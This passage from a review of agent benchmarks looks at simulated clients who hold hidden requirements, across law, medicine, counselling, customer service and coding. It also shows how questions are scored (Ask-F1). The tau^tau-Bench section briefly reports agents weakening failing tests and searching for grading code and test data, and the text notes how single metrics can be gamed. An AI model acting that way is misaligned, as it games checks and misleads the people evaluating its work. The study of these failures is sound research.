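Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 did best, uncovering 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and uncovered 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and uncovered 8%. When the models could reason before each question, most asked fewer questions, and only three uncovered more requirements. All seven models are about a year old.

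Results also varied with the kind of requirement. DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered 48% of requirements about how visitors use the site and 46% about its content, but only 1% about its visual style. No other model did better on style. Jin and colleagues conclude that models neglect subjective preferences. That may be right, but it would be odd for a model with 20 questions to hardly ever ask what a website should look like. The judge may have given no credit for broad questions about appearance when the hidden requirement was a particular colour. Reading the transcripts would settle this.

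### Law: facts that hurt the client's case

A client in a lawsuit has more reason than a website owner to withhold information. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil cases from the first consultation to the judgment on appeal. In one case, the client paid a property company 10 million yuan and got 2 million back. To recover the remaining 8 million, his lawyer argues that the payment was a loan. The bank transfer is marked as a loan, but the company's receipt describes the money as payment for land, which supports the company's likely defence that the client was an investor. If the lawyer first learns of the receipt in court, the lawyer will be poorly prepared to answer that defence.

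The researchers considered the personality traits used in earlier simulators too coarse for ordinary litigants. They replaced them with four traits, each of which can be high, medium or low:

- Legal literacy: a client with low literacy confuses legal concepts and describes the dispute as an everyday grievance.
- Willingness to disclose: an unwilling client softens or postpones damaging facts, gives minimal answers when pressed, and opens up only as trust grows.
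- Emotional stability: an unstable client may question the lawyer's competence or stop absorbing advice after bad news.
- Narrative skill: an unskilled client jumps around in time, repeats things and leaves the lawyer to work out the order of events.

The four traits describe separate obstacles. A client who can't tell a story in order needs help with the chronology, while one who is hiding a receipt might tell the story in order but leave out the receipt.

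The facts came from 75,309 pairs of public judgments, each pair covering a trial and its appeal. A language model extracted the claims, facts and evidence, and was instructed to leave a field empty if the judgment didn't contain the information. Simulated clients see only their own side's facts and evidence. The disputes are real, but a judgment contains only what reached the court. If a litigant successfully hid a document from everyone, it is missing from the simulation, so the simulated client can't hide it.

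A language model also assigned the traits. When it rated more than 60% of clients as medium on a trait, the researchers randomly changed some of those ratings to high or low. The resulting set of clients is varied, but it doesn't reflect how common each type is among real litigants.

Zuo and colleagues checked the traits in 50 simulated cases. They gave a judge model each conversation without the settings, and it scored the client's behaviour from 0 to 10.

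| Setting for all four traits | Legal literacy | Disclosure | Emotional stability | Narrative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 6.5 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Low | 4.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The clients' legal literacy changed strongly with the setting, but their disclosure barely changed. The judge rated even clients who were supposed to withhold damaging facts as generally cooperative and fairly forthcoming. The traits also affected each other. Lowering only narrative skill reduced the legal literacy score from 8.0 to 7.2, the same drop as lowering legal literacy itself.

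The disclosure scores may have arisen because the model was too helpful to withhold anything, or because the judge could not detect what it withheld. The judge saw only the conversation, not the client's facts, so a client who smoothly concealed the receipt would have looked completely candid. Comparing each conversation with the client's list of facts would show whether the client withheld anything.

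A much larger human evaluation collected 18,992 ratings from 217 people with legal training, recruited from law schools. They gave the simulated clients an average of 8.96 out of 10 for behaving consistently with their role. This score reflected whether clients acted in their own interests and sounded different from lawyers and judges. The raters didn't judge whether clients who were meant to be secretive behaved that way, so this evaluation didn't test it either.

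Zuo and colleagues don't break down the lawyers' scores by type of client, so it isn't known how much a secretive or confused client harms an AI lawyer's work. Another of their experiments suggests the harm could be large. When they deleted or reversed the claims, evidence and arguments in a lawyer's draft and reran the trial, the lawyer's score at the first trial fell from 55 to 28 out of 100. A fact the lawyer never gets from the client would leave a similar gap in the draft, though usually a smaller one.

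### Medicine: symptoms the patient forgets or plays down

Patients usually want their doctor to know what is wrong, but they don't know which details matter. In the 2,428 general-practice records behind Chen, Liu and colleagues' (2026) *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, the average case has 4.9 symptoms. The patient mentions 2.2 of them in the opening complaint, and the doctor learns about the rest later in the visit. These omissions come from real consultations, whereas in most simulators the author decides what the client leaves out.

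The simulated patient combines one of these records with a persona, which covers the patient's personality, command of the language, memory for medical history and degree of confusion. Some of the personalities are general, such as impatient and verbose. Another is especially troublesome in a doctor's office, the patient who wants to please and plays down the symptoms. Memory and confusion matter because a patient can't report an operation she has forgotten, however much she trusts the doctor. The doctor has to ask in a different way or look for the information elsewhere.

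The agent can question the patient, examine her, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe treatment or refer her to a specialist. Chen and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points when the agent had to question the patient instead of receiving her history at the start. Having to choose tests lowered accuracy by another 7.0 points.

Two senior physicians audited 32 complete conversations, one with a standard patient persona and one with a difficult persona for each of the 16 agent models tested. They judged 96.9% of the simulated patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible for a real patient. The patient's behaviour matched the assigned persona in 87.5% of conversations, or about 28 of the 32. Standard patients are presumably easy to play, so most of the mismatches were probably among the 16 difficult ones, where the match rate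 would then be closer to 75%.

The physicians were instructed to mark a turn as inconsistent only if it contained unsupported or contradictory information, so omissions didn't count as errors. If the agent asked about chest pain and the patient answered only about her cough, the turn would pass. With a forgetful persona, it is also hard to tell whether an omission was deliberate or the model failed to use the record. Fixing the forgotten items in advance would have allowed the physicians to check for them.

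When an agent asks for something that isn't in the patient's record, GPAgentBench-2K replies that the result is unavailable, which avoids inventing medical facts. The agent's prompt lists the examinations and tests that have results, so that it doesn't waste requests. But these are the tests the original doctor thought worth ordering. If the list includes troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the agent can guess that the doctor was worried about the patient's heart.

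In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 hospital cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive ones. A doctor, human or AI, starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers only what the doctor asks. It declines requests that are too vague and doesn't interpret the findings.

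If the doctor orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. A doctor who orders an unnecessary thyroid test, for example, gets an ordinary result. A reply of "not available" would reveal that the original doctors hadn't needed the test and would penalize a doctor following a different but reasonable line of inquiry.

However, nobody can check an invented result against the file. A made-up normal result might wrongly rule out a disease the real patient could have had, or it might hint at the diagnosis, because the gatekeeper knows what the diagnosis is. The method is also riskier for professional tasks than for diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the thyroid test showed, but if the simulated audit manager invents a deadline, the agent may reorganize the whole deliverable around it. The grader would need a list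 of such inventions to judge the work fairly.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. It correctly diagnosed 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for the physicians.

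These results compare the AI and the physicians on how well they chose questions and tests and how well they reasoned from the answers. But a gatekeeper is much more cooperative than a patient. It doesn't forget, get confused or play anything down, so a doctor only has to work out what to ask. Putting a patient with a poor memory between the doctor and the case file would make the test harder.

### Counselling: clients who resist

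Unlike a patient who forgets but is still trying to help, a counselling client often pushes back against the conversation itself. Counsellors call this resistance, meaning that the client avoids or limits what she says about herself because it makes her anxious. Language models simulate resistance poorly. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients often start out resistant but give in after a few turns. The AI counsellor then appears to have helped and scores higher, even if it only sounded sympathetic.

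In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ResistClient to overcome this. They started with real counselling conversations in Chinese and used a language model to summarize each client's current problems, older vulnerabilities, recent triggers, factors that kept the problems going, and strengths.

The conversations contained little resistance, which the researchers attribute partly to ethical constraints and to the removal of sensitive material before publication. They therefore had a language model add more. The model looked for a remark by the counsellor that would probably touch on one of the client's vulnerabilities, then rewrote the client's reply and up to three later turns. The resistance could be controlling, emotional, defensive or avoidant, or take the form of outward compliance. Professional counsellors checked and corrected the labels for each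 reply. The result was 1,849 sessions, 1,761 of them with resistance.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on these sessions. In a second stage, they taught it to consider the client's background and the current situation, then choose a type of reaction before replying. Experts scored each step and whether the reply matched the chosen reaction.

ResistClient was compared with three other ways of simulating a client, using 50 full sessions with the same AI counsellor. Experts rated the realism of the simulated clients from 0 to 3.

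| Simulated client | Cooperative replies | Average turns | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background profile only | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| Random emotions added at each turn | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| Profile with low receptivity | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a general trait is a poor substitute for a professional one. A client with low receptivity resisted almost as often as ResistClient, but the experts found it clearly less realistic. The researchers explain that it kept resisting in the same way, while ResistClient's reactions depended on what the counsellor had said. However, only ResistClient had special training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trait. ResistClient also scored slightly lower for consistency with its profile, at 1.75 against 1.83.

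It is also unclear how much a simulated client should resist. Liu and colleagues treat a lower rate of cooperation as a stronger challenge, but a simulator could easily become more difficult than real clients. The experts could judge whether a reply was believable, but they couldn't confirm that real clients would resist about 40% of the time, because the original conversations had lost that information. The test of whether ResistClient resists at the right moments has the same problem, because the expected reactions were those in the rewritten conversations. ResistClient scored 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 61% on a measure that combines how often the resistance was correct with how much of the expected resistance was produced, but ResistClient had trained on conversations of the same kind.

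Qin and colleagues built a similar client without training a new model. Their prompt gives each client a set of core beliefs, such as that other people always end up criticizing the client, and makes the model reason through them before it replies. If the topic touches one of those beliefs and the counsellor's approach seems to confirm it, the client becomes defensive. Otherwise, the client usually cooperates. Four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy rated how well the replies in 120 conversations matched the intended type of resistance. Average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, depending on the model playing the client.

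A simulated client built to resist is not a useful test if the counsellor can avoid triggering the resistance. When general-purpose models played the counsellor, these clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns, because the models mostly asked for information or explained psychology and avoided the difficult subject. A judge model still gave them the highest scores on most measures. A consulting agent could likewise avoid resistance by never raising a topic the client is likely to dispute, such as the budget.

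### What an expert can contribute without writing prompts

To build the simulators described so far, researchers had to turn professional knowledge into prompts, labels or training data. An experienced counsellor can usually tell when a simulated patient sounds wrong, but may not know how to instruct a language model to fix it. Louie, Nandi and colleagues addressed this problem in *Roleplay-doh* (2024), an early system for creating simulated patients to train new counsellors.

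The expert chats with a simulated patient and praises, criticizes or rewrites individual replies. A language model turns each piece of feedback into a principle, a written rule for the patient's later behaviour. The expert can then continue the conversation and see whether the patient has improved.

An audit partner could use the same method on the simulated audit manager. Suppose the agent asks about the confidence level and the manager replies with a complete, neatly organized specification. The partner comments that no manager she knows would do that during the busy season. The system might turn this into the principle "When asked about one setting, answer in a few words and don't mention the others." The partner can thus contribute what she knows from experience without understanding disclosure rules.

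Louie and colleagues found that GPT-4 often ignored the experts' principles, so they added a step that checks each reply before it is sent. The system turns the principles into yes-or-no questions, picks the ones that apply at that point in the conversation, and rewrites the reply if any answer is no. This improved the quality of the replies and how well they followed the principles by about 30%. In a study with 25 counselling experts, both the experts who had created the simulated patients and other counsellors judged that the method made the simulations more like real patients.

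The experiment shows that a model can follow experts' comments more closely when its replies are checked, but not that the comments cover everything important. Experts react to what is on the screen, so they readily notice a patient who talks too openly but may miss one who never raises a subject that real patients usually do. Two experts could also write conflicting principles, because each has worked with different people.

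### Who supplied the content, and who checked it?

The gatekeeper's hidden content comes from published cases, apart from the results it invents. The other simulators compare as follows.

| Simulator | Source of the hidden content | Who or what checked the client | What the check could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReqElicitGym | Doctoral students, working from complete website instructions | Comparison with 33 recorded interviews | Wrong decisions about which questions are relevant |
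| LegalWorld | Court judgments, with traits assigned by a model | A judge model, and 217 people with legal training | Facts that the client successfully concealed |
| GPAgentBench-2K | Records of real consultations | Two senior physicians | Symptoms left out by mistake |
| ResistClient | Real counselling conversations, with resistance added by a model | Professional counsellors | Whether real clients resist as often or in the same ways |
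| Roleplay-doh | Experts' comments on a simulated patient | The same experts and other counsellors | Habits of real patients that no expert mentioned |

Most of these checks examine what the client said, because false statements and unnatural phrases are easier to spot than omissions. To find omissions, someone has to identify, for each item on the client sheet, the first question that should have led the client to reveal it, and then check whether the client did. With six requirements per project, as in ReqElicitGym, this might take a few minutes per conversation, and it would have shown whether LegalWorld's secretive clients withheld anything.

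The sheet should also include the reason for withholding each item, because the reason determines what the agent must do to learn it. The simulated audit manager might leave out the 10% tolerable error because he assumes everyone on the team knows it, so any direct question should bring it out. If he is embarrassed that last year's sample was too small, he might answer vaguely at first and explain only when the agent asks what happened last year. If he hasn't decided yet, repeated questions may not help until the agent shows him how many rows each choice would mean testing.

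## How do agents fare on whole projects with a client to interview?

The agents in ReqElicitGym interview a client about a website but don't have to build it. On a real project, the person who interviews the client usually also has to read the client's documents, do the work, and notice halfway through that the documents leave something out. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), from Princeton University and Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, combines these jobs. The agent acts as an outside developer for an airline, online shop, phone company or bank, and has to deliver a complete customer-service system. Simulated customers then contact the finished system, as in the original τ-bench, and the agent's score depends on how many of them the system serves correctly.

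The agent has up to eight hours. It gets the company's records, access to the company's data through its software, a choice of language models to run the system on, and a spending limit per customer conversation. In 14 of the 53 tasks it inherits someone else's faulty code, and in 20 of the 53 it has a client to question.

### How a policy becomes records and a client

Shi and colleagues split the written policy for service staff on how to treat customers into atomic facts, which are statements that someone can check one at a time. For example, the bank's rule on using other banks' cash machines becomes three facts: the fee is 1% of the withdrawal, it can't exceed $2.50, and it applies to the cash the machine actually pays out. They check by hand that the facts together cover the whole policy.

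Language models then write the kinds of records a business might keep, with particular facts assigned to each. The cash-machine facts appear in an email thread where staff discuss a customer who asks for $200 but gets $60 because the machine runs out of notes. Other emails, call transcripts and flowcharts contain none of these facts, or give a rule that a later decision replaced. The four companies have a total of 3,328 facts and 2,868 records.

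For a task with a client, the researchers take some facts out of the records and give them only to the simulated client. A program inserts those facts into a fixed template to make the client's prompt, so the client model can't leak any other part of the policy. In one retail task, the client is the head of customer support and has 19 facts. Thirteen of them are in no record. The records contradict each other on the other six, and only the client can tell the agent which version is current. The client can also confirm or reject the agent's reading of one other rule that people often misread. The client tells the agent to consult the records about everything else.

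Each fact on the client's list has an identifier, so researchers can mark which facts came up in the conversation. The agent never obtained the unmarked facts, since no document contains them in usable form. Marking facts is harder when the client sheet is a paragraph of prose, because two readers might count the requirements differently. But the client's replies are free text from a language model, so someone also has to check that the client stated each fact correctly.

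### What the agents asked

Shi and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a coding program, with one attempt per task. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 23.9%. Systems built by an expert scored 82.2%, but the expert had co-authored the benchmark and worked from the list of facts. The expert's score therefore shows what is achievable with complete information and is weak evidence of how a human developer would do.

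| Company | Tasks | Tasks with a client | Facts | Facts held by clients | Claude Opus 5 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 2 | 85 | 14 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Online shop | 6 | 3 | 119 | 19 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Phone company | 6 | 3 | 155 | 29 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Bank | 35 | 12 | 2,969 | 82 | 5.9% | 79.8% |

The bank's tasks make up two-thirds of the total and pull the average down. If the four companies were weighted equally, Claude Opus 5 would score 45.7%.

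On the tasks with a client, agents asked at most four questions before submitting, although the researchers report that 20 to 25 requirements were available only from the client. Messages to the client made up 0.3% of all the agents' tool calls. That share probably includes the 33 tasks without a client, but excluding them would raise it to only about 1%.

Agents asked questions when two records conflicted or when a record referred to a missing document. When the records didn't cover a subject, agents didn't ask about it, though such questions would have revealed most of the client's facts. The retail client's 13 unrecorded facts fall under ten areas, such as refunds, returns and exchanges. The client is instructed to answer completely when asked about one of these areas, so ten questions could have recovered all 13 facts.

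In one published run on that task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found that the records mentioned refund waiting times and a standard sentence for transferring customers to a person, but gave neither. About four minutes in, it asked the client for both in a single message and got them. It then wrote the system, passed all ten of its own tests, and submitted after 18 minutes without asking for the other 17 of the 19 facts the client held. The system scored 59.7%, compared with 85.8% for the expert's. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to parts of the policy that the agent's tests didn't cover, but they don't say how many of those parts were held by the client.

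Across all the tasks with a client, builds scored 0.16 on average when the agent asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because the tasks and models also vary. Scores on the bank's tasks are low whatever the agent does, so if agents asked less there, the same gap would appear even if the answers were useless. A more careful model might also both ask more and program better.

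The existing tasks allow a fairer comparison, because three pairs of banking tasks appear to differ only in whether a client holds some of the facts. However, the published scores are averaged by company, so they don't show results for individual tasks. Even if they did, three pairs would probably be too few to show much, with one attempt per task and scores this low.

Some of the agents' reluctance may come from the setup. Their brief, a README file, describes the records, the required files and the spending limit, but doesn't mention that they can question a client. The agent has a tool for talking to the client, which other instructions may explain. According to the client's prompt, the developer's job is also to work the rules out from the records, "not to interview you point by point". A real head of customer support who knew that 13 rules were unwritten would probably mention it at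 the first meeting.

### Failures to ask and failures of engineering

Some agents identified missing information but didn't ask the client for it. One listed open questions in its planning notes but never put them to the client. Another searched three times for a memo cited in the records, called the gap "inherent to the task" and submitted its work without the missing figure of $2,500, which the client would have supplied. A third stopped with 6.6 hours left, without having asked about nineteen requirements.

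But failing to ask the client can't explain most of the shortfall on the bank's tasks. Three tasks use all the bank's records and have no client, and the systems built for them served one customer in 93 correctly. The agents searched roughly 1,700 files by keyword and opened fewer than 80. Keyword search works for finding a function in a program, but a rule in an email thread may contain none of the search terms.

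The system's design also affected the score. In 92% of builds, the agent put a single model in charge of the whole conversation. In a separate test on the phone company's tasks, the researchers added a one-line hint to sort requests by type and review each action before taking it, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. On average, the finished systems used only about half of their spending limit, but in 21 builds the system exceeded it, and in ten of those the penalty reduced the score to zero. In six builds, the agent responded to a failed test by weakening the test.

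A few failures combined both problems. In ten tasks, the company's software contains planted faults. For instance, a booking may succeed but return an error. The client knows about the faults but confirms one only if the agent reports what it saw. Agents that reported the false error learned how to recover from it. One agent that did not report it built a system that told a customer a successful booking had failed. No agent noticed that long lists of search results continued on another page, so none could ask about it.

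In 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the model and program, agents also searched for the test data, the grading code or the instructions for the simulated customers. They found none of it because the researchers had kept it out of the environment. Anyone who builds a simulated client has to keep the client sheet out of the environment too, or an agent may read it instead of asking the client.

### A customer who has to approve the work

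Agents in τ^τ-bench mainly need information from the client, but in *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) they also need the customer's cooperation. Its 50 tasks come from the procedures of a payments company, and the researchers' own solutions take a median of about 100 tool calls. The simulated customer has private facts, preferences and documents, and can use tools to submit a document or approve a transaction. An approval covers only the terms the customer saw, so the agent has to ask again if the fee changes.

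In one task, a customer has $60 in reserve and needs it to pay for a review that costs $50 and takes ten minutes. The company can release the money for free, but too late for the deadline. It can also release the money immediately for $10, which leaves exactly $50, or for $10.01, which leaves the customer a cent short. Only the $10 option works, but it brings the total fees to $60, and the customer has set a limit of $50. In the researchers' solution, the customer agrees to raise the limit to $60 and then approves the request.

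A client sheet for a task like this has to include both the client's opening position and how far the client will move from it. If the sheet included only the $50 limit, the result would vary from run to run, as it did in τ-bench when an instruction left out the payment card.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 64.0% of the tasks while following all the rules on the way, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%. Zhao and colleagues also tested a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with different information:

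| What the agent received | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|
| The customer's opening request only | 43.3% |
| The same, plus the company documents that apply | 50.0% |
| Everything the customer knows, in the opening request | 70.0% |

This is better evidence of how much having to ask hurts performance than anything in τ^τ-bench, because the tasks and the checks stay the same. For this model, learning the customer's facts was a much bigger obstacle than finding the right documents. But the last condition removes more than the need to ask. It also has no simulated customer to make mistakes, and the agent reads every fact in one message instead of having to collect and remember them over a long conversation. A stronger model might also lose less from having to ask.

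Zhao and colleagues found that the simulated customer broke the rules on taking turns in four of 50 tasks, for example by approving several transactions at once. They found no such errors after clarifying the prompt. They also ran another agent, Qwen3.8-27B, with four different models playing the customer, and its success rate varied only from 30.7% to 36.0%. This suggests that the choice of customer model matters little, but all four could be too cooperative in the same way. The turn-taking check also doesn't cover whether the customer gave the right facts.

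### Finding the colleague who knows

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software company in which an agent can message its colleagues on an internal chat system. A language model plays each colleague from a profile with a name, role, responsibilities and projects. The 175 tasks are meant to be clear enough that the agent doesn't need to question whoever assigned them, but it may need something from a colleague.

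In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for contacting the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous ones. Because the instructions name him, the task tests whether the agent asks but not whether it can work out whom to ask. In another task, a simulated project manager comments on the agent's report, and the agent earns one of the task's eight points for acting on the comments. This is an early, very small example of a simulated supervisor.

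The agents often handled their colleagues badly. One asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it gave a different user that person's name. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of all tasks, but that score is from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models. Scores were particularly low on tasks that used the chat system. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of poor communication skills, although those tasks could also have been harder in other ways.

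The simulated colleagues seem to have made few errors. Xu et al. examined an early version of all 41 tasks that involve colleagues and found one faulty run, which they traced to an ambiguous role description and fixed. This is far below the error rates in the τ²-bench audit, but the jobs are hardly comparable, because most exchanges with a colleague took only a few hundred tokens and the model had few chances to forget or invent anything. If the check covered one run per task, one fault in 41 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

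Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, measured the effect of not knowing whom to ask. They ran each of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench in three versions, keeping the customer, the data and the test of success the same. In the first, the agent uses the shop's tools itself. In the second, it has to message one specialist who has all the tools. In the third, six specialists with uninformative names such as Aster and Boreal each have some of the tools, and the agent has to find out who can do what.

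Four OpenAI models averaged 83% success with direct access, 74% with one specialist and 45% with six. Going from one specialist to six lowered success by 63 percentage points for GPT-5.2, the oldest model, but only 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 18 tasks, an 11-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents usually found the right specialist but often failed to get what they needed. Every model contacted the right specialist at least 62% of the time, but GPT-5.2 got the right one to act only 27% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%. In 72 of the 118 failed runs with six specialists, the agent approached the right source for a missing fact and still didn't obtain it. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the simulated specialist answered badly. A human reader could judge from those 72 conversations, but until someone does, it would be wrong to treat the whole drop as a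 weakness of the agents.

The specialists are also less helpful than most colleagues. They never say what they can do or refer the agent to anyone else, so an agent that asks the wrong specialist gets no help finding the right one. In a real office, somebody like Alex usually knows whom to ask.

### When the people disagree

Hsu and Lu's specialists have tools and information but no preferences of their own. On professional projects, people often want different things, and one of them may have the authority to overrule the others.

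In the audit task, for example, suppose the manager still wants 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error, but the partner who will sign the audit wants a tolerable error of 5%. The manager's figures give a sample of 65 rows, and the partner's give 230. An agent that asks only the manager gets a clear answer but delivers the wrong sample. An agent that asks both and uses the midpoint, 7.5%, gets 112 rows, which neither of them asked for. The agent should tell the manager and the partner that they disagree and find out who decides, probably the partner. A grader could check this easily, because only 230 rows would be correct and the messages would show whether the agent had raised the conflict.

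No benchmark described here tests that whole sequence. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest, testing 26 models on different parts of the problem separately. In one test, users of different rank give instructions that may conflict, and the agent has to follow the higher-ranking user. For example, a chief executive might stop work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the valid instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. But the agent sees every request at once, together with each person's rank, so it doesn't have to discover the conflict or find out who is in charge. Authority in an office also depends on the subject. For example, the finance director outranks the golf club's concierge manager, but the manager knows which screenshots new staff need.

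In another test by Yang and colleagues, the agent schedules a meeting by asking simulated users when they are available. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 85.2% of cases when users gave all their constraints at the start and 75.0% when they gave only some. The researchers warn that these results, unlike those from BizAgentBench, depend on which model plays the users.

Agents may also be too ready to compromise. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), five models had to divide a company's resources after hearing from four advisers with conflicting views. The more a model engaged with the advisers, the more moderate its decision was. Moderation may be wise in some business decisions, but in the audit task it leads to 112 rows.

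The simulated stakeholders can have the same weakness. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of healthcare management, cites evidence that language models playing opponents in political debates drift from their assigned views toward the model's own, and that groups of models converge more than groups of people. If the manager and the partner were in the same conversation, they might agree on a number before the agent did anything. Separate conversations, each with its own client sheet, would prevent this. The partner's sheet would also have to specify whether anything could change the 5%, as in BizAgentBench, where the customer's fee limit can change only if the scenario allows it.

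## How are an agent's questions scored, and does asking improve the work?

Suppose three agents each send the audit manager a correct list of 65 rows. The first asked him for the confidence level and the tolerable error. The second guessed 90% and 10% and happened to be right. The third asked for both values and thirty other things, including his preferred font. A grader who looks only at the list gives all three full marks, but the manager would probably want to work again only with the first.

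To tell these agents apart, a grader has to measure the quality of the deliverable, the share of hidden requirements the agent uncovered, and the burden on the client. An agent can game any one of these measures if it is the only one scored. It can improve the deliverable by guessing, especially when the hidden value is a common default. It can uncover nearly every requirement by asking about everything, and reduce the burden to zero by never writing to the client.

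Most research on combining these measures uses programming and database tasks, where a program can check the result, and some uses research reports. In none of these studies does a real person answer the agent's questions.

### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which Scale AI released in April 2026, combines uncovered requirements and burden in a single score. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues took 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent has to turn into SQL queries. Human annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task.

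Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

Each gap in HiL-Bench must be plausible in real work, prevent a correct result, have exactly one resolution and fit the existing task. The agent must also be unable to guess the resolution, find it in the files or infer it from the answer to another gap. The rule about guessing excludes common defaults such as three retries, and would probably exclude the audit manager's 90% too. HiL-Bench therefore covers gaps where asking is the only sensible option, a narrower set than a client's hidden requirements.

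The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without anyone to ask, and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Most gaps appear only after the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the request.

The agent asks questions through a tool. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions this model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions. It rejects questions that are too broad and fills only one gap per question. An agent that asked the audit manager for both values in one message would get only one of them and have to ask again, although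 a real manager would probably prefer a single message.

The score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks six questions, of which three each resolve a different gap and three are irrelevant. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. If an agent instead asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps out of five, its recall is 0.8 but its precision is only 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is about 0.15. The ordinary average would be 0.44.

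An agent can raise its score by repeating itself, because the formula still counts a question as relevant when it asks about a gap the agent has already resolved. If the agent with six questions asked six more that rephrased its successful ones, 9 of its 12 questions would be relevant and its Ask-F1 would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, although the client would have revealed nothing new. Counting only the first successful question about each gap would prevent this, and the agent's score for the 12 questions would be about 0.38.

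### What the scores showed

Across database and software tasks combined, four leading models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they received all the missing information at the start, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The table shows the results for each kind of task separately.

| Tasks | Model | Passed, full information | Passed, able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
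|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
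| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If each gap had an independent 61% chance of being resolved, the agent would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. It actually passed 39%. A report graded with a rubric would lose some marks for each missed requirement instead of failing outright, so the same questioning would lower its score much less.

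Ask-F1 is also a poor predictor of which agent completes the most tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. Irrelevant questions lower an agent's precision but don't harm its code, and an agent that finds two of four gaps has better recall but still fails the task.

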